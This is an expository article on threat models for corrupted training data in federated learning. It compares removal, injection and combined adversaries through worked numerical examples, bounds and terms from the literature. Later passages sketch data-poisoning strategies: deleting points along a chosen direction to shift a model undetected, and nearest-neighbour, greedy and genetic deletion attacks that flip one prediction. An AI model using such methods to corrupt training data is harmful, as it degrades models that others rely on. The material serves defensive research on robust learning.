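# Three adversary models for corrupted distributed training data: removing points, injecting points, and doing both

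## Training data held by many clients, and how its corruption is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client computes on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and supplied its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, also mention credit-risk prediction at WeBank and a drug-discovery project that joins more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

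Because the data stays with the clients, anyone who controls part of it can tamper with it unseen by the server and so corrupt the model. They may delete genuine data points, add false ones, or do both. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when part of a sample is bad, covers the same three kinds of corruption in ordinary samples. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library for testing defences, describes robust estimation of a mean as a simplified case of robust federated learning: each client contributes one vector, all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and the server combines the vectors once. A small set of numbers is therefore enough to show how far each kind of corruption can shift an estimate, but not how damage builds up over thousands of rounds or among clients whose honest data differ.

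### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round of federated training. The server picks some eligible clients, such as phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, and sends them the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data, which adjusts the model's parameters to fit that data better, and returns the change, called an update. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model. With phones as clients, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and a model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. With organisations as clients, there are usually between 2 and 100, and most take part every round.

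The average is weighted. In the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, a client that holds *n*ₖ of the *n* training points gets weight *n*ₖ/*n*. To see why, suppose the model is a single number that estimates the average of all the data. Client A holds the values 1, 2 and 3, and client B holds only 6. If each client trains until its squared error is as small as possible, A returns 2 and B returns 6. The server computes (3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/4 = 3, which is the average of the four pooled values. An unweighted average would have given 4, because B's single point would have counted as much as A's three together.

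For a neural network the match is no longer exact. McMahan and colleagues warn that averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can in general produce an arbitrarily bad model. In their experiments, averaging worked well when the networks started from the same parameters, as they do in each round because every client receives the same model.

### What the server cannot check

Avent and colleagues note that "data sanitization", a defence that inspects the data and removes bad points, generally requires access to the clients' data or to similar data, so it does not work directly in the federated setting. The server sees only the clients' messages, which reveal little about the underlying data. For example, a client that holds 5 and 5 and a client that holds 0 and 10 both report a mean of 5 from two points.

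In the version of the algorithm printed in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), each client reports its own number of points along with its update. If client B above claimed nine points instead of one, the server would compute (3 × 2 + 9 × 6)/12 = 5 instead of 3, and it could not tell from the message that the count was false.

Privacy protection often hides clients' individual updates from the server as well. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server learns only the weighted average. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) defines the protocol so that it hides each client's parameters and weight from both the server and the other clients. The server cannot single out a strange update because it never sees individual updates.

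Where the server does see separate updates, an unusual one may still come from an honest client. One person's typing, for example, does not represent the whole population's, and González and colleagues point out that defences can mistake honest updates from unusual clients for outliers and discard them.

Checking the client's software would help only in part. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), who work on Google's systems, concede in *Federated Learning in Practice* that "even verification of client-side work can be difficult". Proof that a phone ran the right program also doesn't show that the data were genuine. Avent and colleagues suggest that a phone's hardware might one day certify that an update came from pictures taken by its own camera, though the owner could still photograph anything.

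*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newer system for Gboard, in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it to a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of server hardware that runs only programs published beforehand. The training then takes place on the server. For a Japanese language model, the system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days, while the older system had drawn on 8.5 million devices in 38 days. Google's operators still cannot read the data, but the program inside the sealed hardware can, so a published program could in principle screen the points before training on them. It would catch impossible values but have much more trouble detecting false values that look plausible.

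### Measuring a corrupted sample

Suppose a clean sample, meaning the genuine points before any corruption, has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The *empirical distribution* of a sample gives every point equal weight, here 1/5. If one point is removed, the weight of each remaining point rises to 1/4. If two points share a value, that value has their combined weight.

The adversary's *budget* is the number *k* of points it may remove, inject or replace. As a fraction, the budget is ε = *k*/*n*, where *n* is the size of the clean sample, even if the corruption changes the sample's size. For example, if the clean sample has five points and the adversary may corrupt one, then *k* = 1 and ε = 0.2.

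Three estimates of the centre of a sample matter most:

- The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of points, here 15/5 = 3.
- The *median* is the middle value once the points are in order, also 3. With an even number of points it is the average of the two middle ones.
- The *trimmed mean* drops an equal number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 2, 3 and 4, and again the result is 3.

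A server can combine updates by taking the median or trimmed mean of each model parameter instead of the average. Cao and colleagues say the number of values trimmed from each end should be at least the number of malicious clients, so the trimmed mean can only work when fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

The textbook definition of *bias* is the difference between an estimator's average over many samples and the true value. For corruption, the useful version is the estimate from the corrupted sample minus the estimate from the clean one. For example, replacing 5 with 20 in the sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 raises the mean from 3 to 6, a bias of +3, but leaves the median at 3.

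Two further measures compare whole distributions. *Total variation distance* is the smallest share of the weight that must change to turn one distribution into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in weight at every value. When 20 replaces 5, the weight at 5 falls by 0.2 and the weight at 20 rises by 0.2, so the distance is 0.4/2 = 0.2. *Wasserstein distance* also takes into account how far the weight moves. It is the smallest average distance that the points must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two samples of equal size on a line, it is the average gap between points paired in sorted order. Only the last pair differs here, by 15, so the distance is 15/5 = 3.

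| Sample | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Total variation distance from clean | Wasserstein distance from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (clean) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 20 | 6.8 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

Each corrupted row differs from the clean sample by one replaced point, so the total variation distance is always 0.2, while the bias of the mean ranges from 0.2 to 3.8. Limiting the number of corrupted points therefore doesn't limit the bias of the mean unless there is also a limit on how far a point can lie from the rest. A limit on the Wasserstein distance does, because the mean can never move further than that distance. The mean can also move less. For example, replacing 1 with 0 and 5 with 6 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.4 but leaves the mean at 3, because the two changes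 cancel. Large values have little effect on the median, but as the last row shows, it shifts by one place when a high point replaces a low one. How far the median then moves depends on how close together the middle points are.

### A ten-point dataset

Suppose one client holds the ten values 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. They add up to 50, so the mean is 5. The fifth and sixth values are both 5, so the median is also 5. Trimming two points from each end leaves 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, whose mean is 5 as well. The three estimates agree because the values are symmetric around 5. In the empirical distribution, the values 4, 5 and 6 have weight 0.2 each, and 2, 3, 7 and 8 have weight 0.1 each.

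The *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, measures the spread. The squared distances are 9, 4, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 4 and 9, which sum to 30, so the variance is 30/10 = 3. If the ten values are a random draw from a large population with that variance, chance alone will typically put their mean a little over half a unit away from the population's mean. A bias much smaller than that would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

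The adversary has a budget of two points, so *k* = 2 and ε = 0.2. The server allows only values from 0 to 10. Because it cannot see the points, it relies on the training program to discard any value outside that range before computing anything. No weight can then move further than 10, so the Wasserstein distance between two permitted samples is at most ten times their total variation distance. The rule works only on clients that run the program as sent, so a Byzantine client, which may send the server any message, can ignore it.

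### Three decisions that fix the threat model

A threat model states what an adversary can and cannot do. Avent and colleagues list five characteristics for federated learning: how the attack enters, whether the adversary can inspect the model, whether clients collude, how often they take part, and whether the attack can change during training. They say the list is incomplete. For corrupted data, the most important decisions are what the adversary may change, what it may see, and where it may use its corruption budget.

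Cao and colleagues describe data poisoning as modifying, adding or deleting examples on malicious clients. Modifying an example is equivalent to deleting it and adding another, so the adversary can delete examples, add them, or do both. The adversary may also be able to do more than corrupt data. Pillutla and colleagues order adversaries by what a corrupted device can do: rewrite its data once before training, rewrite it every round after reading the current model, or replace the training program.

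The adversary's knowledge is harder to specify because authors define knowledge differently. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) grades it as null, partial or complete. For Cao and colleagues, partial knowledge covers the malicious clients' own data and updates, the loss function and the learning rate, and full knowledge also covers every client's data and the server's method of combining updates. Avent and colleagues consider knowledge of the model's parameters, which a participating client normally receives. For a sample like the ten points above, the narrower question is whether the adversary sees the actual values before choosing its corruption or knows only the distribution they came from.

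The effect of an adversary's budget depends on which clients it corrupts. A compromised phone may take part in only one training round, while a compromised hospital may take part in all of them. The measured size of an attack also depends on how the corrupted points are spread over clients. Pillutla and colleagues measure corruption as the weighted share of devices that send corrupted updates, regardless of how many of a device's points are false. Suppose that 100 clients hold ten points each and the adversary may corrupt 20 points, or 2 percent of the data. By their measure, the corruption level is 2 percent if the adversary corrupts every point on two clients, and 20 percent if it corrupts one point on each of twenty clients.

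## Defining the removal, injection and combined adversaries

Each adversary attacks a clean sample *S* of *n* points with a budget of *k* points. The definitions are the same whether *S* is one client's data or the pooled data of all clients. A value may occur more than once in *S*, so deleting one 4 from the ten-point dataset leaves the other 4 in place. The learner is whatever program trains on the sample after the attack.

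- The *removal adversary* chooses a group *R* of *k* points in *S* and deletes them. The learner receives *S* without *R*, which has *n* − *k* points.
- The *injection adversary* makes up a group *I* of *k* points and adds them. The learner receives *S* plus *I*, which has *n* + *k* points.
- The *combined adversary* deletes *R* and adds *I*. The learner receives *S* without *R* plus *I*, which again has *n* points.

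In each case *k* is an upper limit, so an adversary may use less than its full budget. The names "removal", "injection" and "combined" are descriptive. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) defines the same three attacks on a finite sample under the names subtractive, additive and nasty noise.

For the ten-point dataset with *k* = 2, suppose that *R* consists of 7 and 8 and that *I* consists of 0 and 1:

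| Adversary | What the learner receives | Number of points | Total variation distance from clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Removal | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Injection | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 12 | 0.167 |
| Combined | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 10 | 0.2 |

Injection gives a distance of 2/12 rather than 2/10 because the false points join a sample that has lost nothing.

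### What each attack leaves intact

A removal adversary deletes some genuine points, so the learner receives only genuine points but not all of them. An injection adversary adds false points but leaves every genuine point in place. A combined adversary can do both, so the data is not guaranteed to be genuine or complete.

This matters to a learner trying to reconstruct the clean sample. Suppose it knows the adversary used its full budget of two points. Under injection, the learner can list all 66 ways of discarding two of the twelve visible points, and one of them recovers *S* exactly. Under removal, there is no finite list of candidates, because the two missing points could have had any values from 0 to 10. Under the combined attack, there are 45 ways to discard two of the ten visible points, and for each, any two values could be missing.

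*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "rectification set" for the possible clean distributions that a statistician considers after seeing corrupted data. It describes contamination as a game in which the adversary moves first and the statistician then tries to correct the corruption. Data changes after training are a different problem because the model is already fixed.

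The number of points can also hint at an attack. If a server has a record that a client held ten points, a report of eight or twelve might raise suspicion, although a phone's data also grows and shrinks in ordinary use. A combined attack leaves the count at ten. In the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, a client's weight is proportional to its number of points, so removal also lowers the weight and injection raises it.

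### The same adversaries acting on a distribution

Much of the theory concerns an adversary that changes the distribution of genuine points, *P*, into another distribution, *Q*, from which the learner draws its sample. The adversary chooses *Q* before the learner draws the sample, so it cannot react to particular points. Below, *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the weights that *P* and *Q* give to a value *x*.

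For removal, the condition is *Q*(*x*) ≤ *P*(*x*)/(1 − ε) for every *x*. The adversary deletes a share ε of the total weight, and dividing what remains by 1 − ε brings the total back to one. A value that loses no weight ends up with *P*(*x*)/(1 − ε), the maximum possible. In the ten-point example, ε = 0.2 and the weight of the value 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, because one point in ten has become one point in eight.

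For injection, *Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*N*, where *N* is any distribution the adversary chooses. Each point the learner draws is genuine with probability 1 − ε and injected with probability ε. Equivalently, *Q*(*x*) ≥ (1 − ε)*P*(*x*) for every *x*, so no value can lose more than a fraction ε of its probability.

For the combined adversary, the total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is at most ε. A value with weight ε or less can therefore disappear entirely, and a value that never occurred in genuine data can appear with weight up to ε.

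In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) present the three distribution versions together and describe removal as selective censoring. Each point drawn from *P* survives with a probability that depends on its value, and *Q* is the distribution of the surviving points. In the example above, the values from 2 to 6 always survive, while 7 and 8 never do. Such censoring can happen without an attacker. For example, a federated system that trains only on phones that are charging and on an unmetered connection may lose much of the data of people whose phones seldom meet those conditions.

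### Removal is injection read backwards

Deleting 7 and 8 from the ten-point dataset leaves eight points, and adding 7 and 8 to those eight restores the original. The same reversal works for distributions. Multiplying the removal condition by 1 − ε gives *P*(*x*) ≥ (1 − ε)*Q*(*x*), which is the injection condition with *P* and *Q* exchanged. The clean distribution is therefore a mixture, *P* = (1 − ε)*Q* + ε*N*, where *N* is the distribution of the weight the adversary deleted.

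Blanc and colleagues use this reversal as their definition. They assign each kind of attack a cost, the budget needed to turn one distribution into another, and define the cost of getting from *P* to *Q* by removal as the cost of getting from *Q* to *P* by injection. The costs depend on direction. Removal can turn the ten points into the eight at a cost of 0.2, but injection cannot do so with any budget, because it cannot delete 7 and 8.

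The symmetry doesn't make the two attacks equally easy to undo, because the learner always starts from the corrupted data. It has to pick out injected points from that data, whereas it has to allow for removed points without being able to observe them.

### Which adversary can imitate which

For distributions, the combined adversary can do anything that either of the other two can do with the same ε. Total variation distance equals the total weight that values lose, which is also the total weight that other values gain. Under injection, a value loses at most ε*P*(*x*), and these losses sum to at most ε. Under removal, *P*(*x*) ≥ (1 − ε)*Q*(*x*), so a value gains at most ε*Q*(*x*), and these gains also sum to at most ε. In both cases, *Q* is within a total variation distance of ε from *P*.

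The imitation requires more care with a finite sample because the three attacks leave different numbers of points. To imitate removal, the combined adversary needs replacement points that the learner will ignore. Vallinayagam and colleagues therefore define removal from a finite sample as replacing points with a blank symbol. In the ten-point dataset, the adversary can replace 7 and 8 with two copies of 99, which the training program will discard as out of range. To imitate the injection of two false points into ten genuine ones, the combined adversary starts with twelve genuine points and replaces two at random with the false points. The result is statistically the same as injection if the genuine points are independent draws from one distribution.

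The removal and injection adversaries cannot imitate each other. Removal never creates a new value, and injection never makes an existing one disappear.

The combined attack can also be carried out as a removal attack followed by an injection attack. If the total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is exactly ε, the weight shared by the two distributions, min(*P*(*x*), *Q*(*x*)) at each value *x*, adds up to 1 − ε. A removal attack can delete everything in *P* outside this shared part, and an injection attack can then add the rest of *Q*.

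For a finite sample, the order of the two steps does not change the result. Deleting 7 and 8 and then adding 0 and 1 leaves the same ten points as adding first and then deleting. An adversary that deleted one of its own false points would waste part of its budget. The order does change the percentages. If removal comes first, the adversary deletes two of ten points and then adds two to make ten again, so each step involves 20 percent. If injection comes first, the sample grows to twelve, so each step involves 2/12, or about 17 percent.

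Vallinayagam and colleagues measure how much the combined adversary gains from its extra freedom when the task is to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. They compare the number of points a test needs for its two worst-case error probabilities to sum to at most 1/10. Up to a constant factor, a test against the combined adversary with budget ε needs no more points than a test against the injection adversary with budget 2ε, or against the removal adversary with a budget slightly above 2ε. The factor of two in the budget cannot be improved in general. For the same ε, and again up to a constant factor, removal never requires more points than injection, even though neither adversary can imitate the other. These results apply only to this task and do not show how far an attack can move an estimated mean.

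### How budgets are counted

Two papers can describe the same attack with different values of ε, most often because one divides by the size of the clean sample and the other by the size of the corrupted sample. For example, if an adversary injects two points into a clean sample of ten, the injected points are 20 percent of the clean sample and about 17 percent of the corrupted sample, which has twelve points.

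Blanc and colleagues let an injection adversary with budget η add *n*η/(1 − η) points, rounded down, to a clean sample of *n* points. This makes η the false share of the corrupted sample. With 40 genuine points and η = 0.2, the adversary may add ten points, which are 20 percent of the resulting 50 but 25 percent of the original 40. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, instead uses *n* for the size of the corrupted sample, which contains (1 − η)*n* genuine points and η*n* false ones, so the false share is again η. If the budget is defined as ε = *k*/*n*, where *k* points are added to a clean sample of *n*, the false share is ε/(1 + ε).

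Removal has the same problem in the other direction. Vallinayagam and colleagues write the condition for distributions as *Q*(*x*) ≤ (1 + ε)*P*(*x*) instead of *Q*(*x*) ≤ *P*(*x*)/(1 − ε). In their version, ε = 0.2 lets the adversary delete only about 17 percent of the clean weight, and deleting 20 percent requires ε = 0.25. Their removal adversary for finite samples, however, may delete a share ε of the original points, so ε stands for two slightly different amounts in the same paper. The difference hardly matters for small budgets. At ε = 0.01, the adversary can delete about 0.99 percent under the first definition and 1 percent under the second.

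A larger discrepancy, a factor of two, depends on whether a replacement counts as one edit or two. Total variation distance counts it once, since the same weight moves from one value to another. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) also counts it once, with an adversary that may replace up to ε*n* points with arbitrary ones, where ε is below 1/2. If deletions and insertions are counted separately, each replacement is two edits, so a guarantee against four edits covers only two replacements.

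The budget may also be random. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) let the number of replaced points vary from sample to sample, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. They do this so that their adversary can reproduce any change of distribution within total variation distance ε. Blanc and colleagues illustrate why a fixed budget can't do this, using a distribution that always produces 0 and a budget of 0.1. In a sample of ten, an adversary with a fixed budget can turn at most one 0 into a 1. An adversary that changes the distribution, so that each point is 1 with probability 0.1, will produce two or more 1s in about 26 percent of samples. The difference matters less in large samples, and Diakonikolas and colleagues assume in their proofs that the adversary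 replaces no more than twice the expected number of points.

Small errors in ε can have large effects. For some pairs of distributions in the testing problem of Vallinayagam and colleagues, a tiny relative increase in ε greatly multiplies the number of points needed under all three adversaries. They also construct cases in which a test designed for a slightly smaller ε than the true one does no better than guessing, however many points it receives. Mistaking a share of the clean sample for a share of the corrupted one causes a smaller error in ε, of less than ε², and they show that errors of that order change the number of points needed by at most a constant factor.

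### Six poisoning models in one paper

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, propose a defence that trains many classifiers on random subsets of the data and lets them vote. What the defence can guarantee depends on what the adversary may do, and they distinguish six cases. In each, the adversary may make at most ρ changes to a dataset of *n* points:

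| Permitted changes | Number of points afterwards | Closest adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | *n* to *n* + ρ | Injection |
| Delete | *n* − ρ to *n* | Removal |
| Modify | *n* | Combined |
| Insert or modify | *n* to *n* + ρ | Combined, with some insertions left unpaired |
| Delete or modify | *n* − ρ to *n* | Combined, with some deletions left unpaired |
| Insert, delete or modify | *n* − ρ to *n* + ρ | Combined, with either kind left unpaired |

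Chen and colleagues omit an "insert or delete" case because deleting *k* points and inserting *k* others has the same effect as modifying *k* points. Kamath also treats the two as equivalent. They produce the same dataset, but they use the same budget only if a deletion and its matching insertion count as one change. With ρ = 2, an adversary that can modify points can replace two of them. If each insertion and each deletion counted as one change, the adversary could replace only one.

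A small example of the voting defence shows why the distinction matters. Suppose ten classifiers each train on a different one of ten points and cast one vote. The adversary can shrink the leading answer's lead by two votes if it deletes two points whose classifiers voted for that answer, or if it inserts two points whose classifiers vote for the runner-up. If it modifies two points so that two votes switch from the leader to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by four. The general formula of Chen and colleagues gives the same result for subsets of one point, requiring a lead of 20 percent of the votes against two insertions or two deletions, and 40 percent against two modifications.

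For the delete-only case, the paper gives the probability that a random subset of the corrupted data contains an altered point as 1. By the paper's own definitions, it should be 0, since deletion leaves only genuine points.

### Names in the literature

Peter Huber introduced the injection model in 1964, in a paper on estimating the centre of a distribution, and statisticians still call it Huber contamination. A year later he studied this model and the total variation model for hypothesis testing. Computer scientists developed their own versions for learning from labelled examples. Leslie Valiant developed "malicious noise" in 1985, and Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz developed "nasty noise" in 2002. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues call their combined adversary the "full adversary" in a paper that first appeared in 2016. In their survey, Diakonikolas and Kane use "strong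 contamination" for a version with a fixed budget.

Removal on its own received less attention. Huber worked out which pair of corrupted distributions is hardest for a test to tell apart under injection and under total variation. Vallinayagam and colleagues gave the corresponding formulas for removal more than 60 years later, in 2026, and remarked that it was surprising nobody had done so before.

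| Name | What the adversary does | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive contamination or noise | Deletes genuine points or genuine weight | Removal |
| Additive contamination or noise | Adds points or weight | Injection |
| Huber contamination | Mixes false weight into the distribution before sampling | Injection, without sight of the sample |
| Malicious noise | Chooses the values of points that chance has selected for corruption | Close to injection |
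| Total variation contamination | Changes the distribution by at most ε before sampling | Combined, without sight of the sample |
| Strong contamination, full adversary | Inspects the sample, then replaces points of its choice | Combined, with sight of the sample |
| Nasty noise | Does the same to labelled examples | Combined, with sight of the sample |

Malicious noise is closer to injection than to the combined attack, even though false points replace genuine ones. As Blanc and colleagues define it, the sample arrives one point at a time, and the adversary controls a random subset of the points. It picks a value for each of these, knowing the earlier points but not the later ones. It cannot choose which genuine points to delete, as it can under nasty noise. A narrower variant of nasty noise, nasty classification noise, lets the adversary change only the labels of the examples it chooses.

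The term "data poisoning" is less precise than the names in the table. Blanc and colleagues use it for injection by an adversary that has seen the sample, while Cao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also use it for deletion and modification.

"Byzantine" has two meanings. Some papers use it for the combined attack on data, in which a client trains honestly on a dataset that has lost genuine points and gained false ones. Others use it for a client that may send the server any message. In the ten-point example, a client that trains honestly can only report a mean within the permitted range of 0 to 10, whatever an adversary has done to its data, while a client that can send any message can report a mean of 1,000. "Data injection" is also ambiguous, because some papers on federated learning use it for a client that sends the server a false model, which doesn't require adding any points to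 its training data.

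## Calculating the damage from removing the farthest points

A removal adversary can only delete genuine points, so the data limit how far it can move an estimate. For the mean, a short calculation gives the exact shift.

Let *m* be the mean of the clean sample, *r* the mean of the removed points and *s* the mean of the survivors. The removed points add up to *kr* and the survivors to (*n* − *k*)*s*, and together they make up the clean total:

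*nm* = *kr* + (*n* − *k*)*s*

Dividing by *n* gives *m* = ε*r* + (1 − ε)*s*. Subtracting *m* from both sides gives 0 = ε(*r* − *m*) + (1 − ε)(*s* − *m*), and therefore

*s* − *m* = −(ε/(1 − ε)) × (*r* − *m*)

The minus sign means that the mean moves away from the points the adversary deletes. If the adversary deletes 7 and 8 from the ten-point dataset, which has mean 5, the removed points have a mean of 7.5, which is 2.5 above the clean mean. With ε = 0.2, the factor ε/(1 − ε) is 0.25, so the mean falls by 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 to 4.375. Averaging the eight remaining points directly gives the same answer, 35/8 = 4.375.

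The factor is about 0.01 for a budget of 1 percent, 0.11 for 10 percent and 1 for 50 percent. With a small budget, the removed points must therefore lie very far from the mean to have much effect. The identity also implies that the adversary lowers the mean most by deleting the *k* largest values and raises it most by deleting the *k* smallest.

### A limit set by the spread of the data

How far out the removed points can lie depends on the variance σ² of the clean sample. A group's average squared distance from *m* is at least the squared distance of the group's own mean from *m*. Applying this to the removed points and the survivors separately gives

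σ² ≥ ε(*r* − *m*)² + (1 − ε)(*s* − *m*)²

By the identity, *r* − *m* equals −((1 − ε)/ε)(*s* − *m*). Substituting this makes the right-hand side (*s* − *m*)² × (1 − ε)/ε, so

|*s* − *m*| ≤ σ√(ε/(1 − ε))

No removal attack with budget ε can shift the mean further than this limit. For the ten points, σ is √3, or about 1.73, so the limit is 1.73 × 0.5 = 0.866. The worst actual attack shifts the mean by 0.625, about 72 percent of the limit. The server's permitted range of 0 to 10 guarantees only that the shift is at most 2.

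Some datasets reach the variance limit exactly. Suppose nine points equal 1 and the tenth equals 91. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 27. Deleting the 91 shifts the mean by 9, to 1, and the limit is 27 × √(0.1/0.9) = 9. The data's tails therefore limit how far deletion can move the mean, but long tails allow a large shift. Income, hospital costs and insurance claims often look more like this example than like the earlier ten points.

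The limit also holds for vectors, because the same argument applies to the points' coordinates along any direction, using the variance in that direction. Robust statisticians call a sample "resilient" if deleting any small fraction of it moves the mean only a little, and a finite variance guarantees some resilience.

### Farthest from what?

"Remove the farthest points" has at least two meanings on the ten-point dataset. It could mean removing the two points farthest from the mean, which are 2 and 8, each 3 away, or the two points farthest up the line, which are 7 and 8.

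| Points removed | Mean | Median | Variance | Total variation distance from clean | Wasserstein distance from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 7 and 8 | 4.375 | 4.5 | 1.73 | 0.2 | 0.625 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

Deleting 2 and 8 leaves 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. They add up to 40, so the mean is still 5, but their squared distances from the mean add up to only 12, so the variance is 12/8 = 1.5, half the original. This would not change a model that predicts only a typical value, but a model that also predicts how much values vary would underestimate the spread, giving a standard deviation of 1.22 instead of 1.73.

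Deleting 7 and 8 leaves 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6. The middle two are now 4 and 5, so the median drops to 4.5. Trimming two points from each end also gives 4.5. Neither estimator fully protects the server, because both rely on having as many genuine points above the centre as below it.

An adversary that repeatedly deletes the point farthest from the current mean partly reverses the shift it caused. After it deletes 8, the mean of the other nine points is about 4.67. The value 2 is now 2.67 away and the value 7 is 2.33 away, so the adversary deletes 2 next and the mean returns to 5.

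Removal can also increase the spread. Deleting the two 5s leaves the sum of squared distances at 30 but divides it among eight points, which raises the variance to 30/8 = 3.75. No other removal of two points can raise it further, because removing points can't increase the sum.

The total variation distance is again 0.2 in every case, but the Wasserstein distance varies. For samples of unequal size on a line, it can be computed by finding the difference between the two samples' shares of points at or below each value, multiplying that difference by the gap to the next value, and adding up the results. Removing 2 and 8 gives differences of 0.1, 0.075, 0.025, 0.025, 0.075 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4. Removing 7 and 8 gives 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.625. This second distance equals the shift in the mean because all the weight moves downwards.

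### Removal from a normal distribution

In a large sample from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1, the shift in the mean depends only on the share removed. If the adversary removes the top share ε, which is every point above some value *z*, the mean drops by φ(*z*)/(1 − ε), where φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at *z*. When ε is 10 percent, *z* is 1.28 and φ(*z*) is 0.1755, so the mean drops by 0.1755/0.9 = 0.195. The identity gives the same figure, since the top tenth has a mean of 1.755 and a ninth of that is 0.195.

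| Share cut from the top | Drop in the mean | Limit for any data with variance 1 | Drop in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.027 | 0.101 | 0.013 |
| 5 percent | 0.109 | 0.229 | 0.063 |
| 10 percent | 0.195 | 0.333 | 0.126 |

The normal distribution has thin tails, so the mean moves much less than the general limit allows, especially for small budgets. As ε shrinks, the drop behaves like ε√(log(1/ε)), up to a constant. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reports that an attacker that hides false points in the tails can shift the mean by the same order.

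These shifts are small compared with the standard deviation of 1, but more data does not reduce them. The random error of a mean is about 1/√*n*, so it shrinks as data is added. It equals the shift from a 5 percent cut when *n* is about 85, and the shift from a 1 percent cut when *n* is about 1,400. Federated systems train on far more data than that, so even a removal attack on 1 percent of the points would shift the mean more than random error does.

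Removing 10 percent of the points, half from each end, leaves the mean at 0 and lowers the variance to 0.62. Removing all 10 percent from the top shifts the mean but lowers the variance less, to 0.71.

The median does better than the mean in the table, and no estimator can improve on the median's worst case. Two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.251 share 90 percent of their probability mass. An adversary with a 10 percent budget can delete everything outside the overlap, whichever distribution the data came from, so the learner receives data from the same distribution either way. Even with unlimited data, its estimate must be off by at least half of 0.251, or 0.126, for one of the two.

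### The same attack in a hundred dimensions

A client's update to a neural network is a long list of numbers, and distance behaves differently in so many dimensions. Suppose each point has 100 independent standard normal coordinates. Its squared distance from the centre is the sum of 100 squared coordinates, so it averages 100 and varies fairly little. The farthest tenth of points start at a squared distance of 118.5, or a distance of about 10.9, compared with about 10 for a typical point.

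Deleting the most distant tenth of the points does almost no damage. The deleted points lie in all directions, so the mean stays at zero, and the variance of each coordinate drops only from 1 to 0.97. In one dimension, deleting the farthest tenth lowers the variance to 0.62.

If the adversary picks one direction and deletes the tenth of points farthest along it, the mean again shifts by 0.195, however many other coordinates there are, because the data in that direction are an ordinary one-dimensional normal sample. The deleted points do not stand out, because their average squared distance from the centre is 102.2, compared with 100 for all points. The adversary can choose a direction that matters to the model, such as one that separates two classes. It can also spread the shift over many coordinates. If it uses the direction in which all 100 coordinates increase equally, each coordinate's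 mean moves by only 0.0195, though the overall shift still has length 0.195.

### Deleting points to change a single prediction

An adversary may not want to move a mean at all. Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, tried to make a classifier mislabel one chosen test example purely by deleting training points. They allowed at most √*n* deletions from a training set of *n* points, and they compared three ways of choosing them:

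- The nearest-neighbour attack deletes the points closest to the target that do not carry the label the attacker wants. It never needs to train a model.
- The greedy attack retrains the classifier once for every possible deletion, makes the one that most reduces the probability of the correct label, and repeats. For 20 deletions from 400 points, this takes 7,810 training runs.
- The genetic attack starts from random groups of *k* points and repeatedly recombines the most effective ones.

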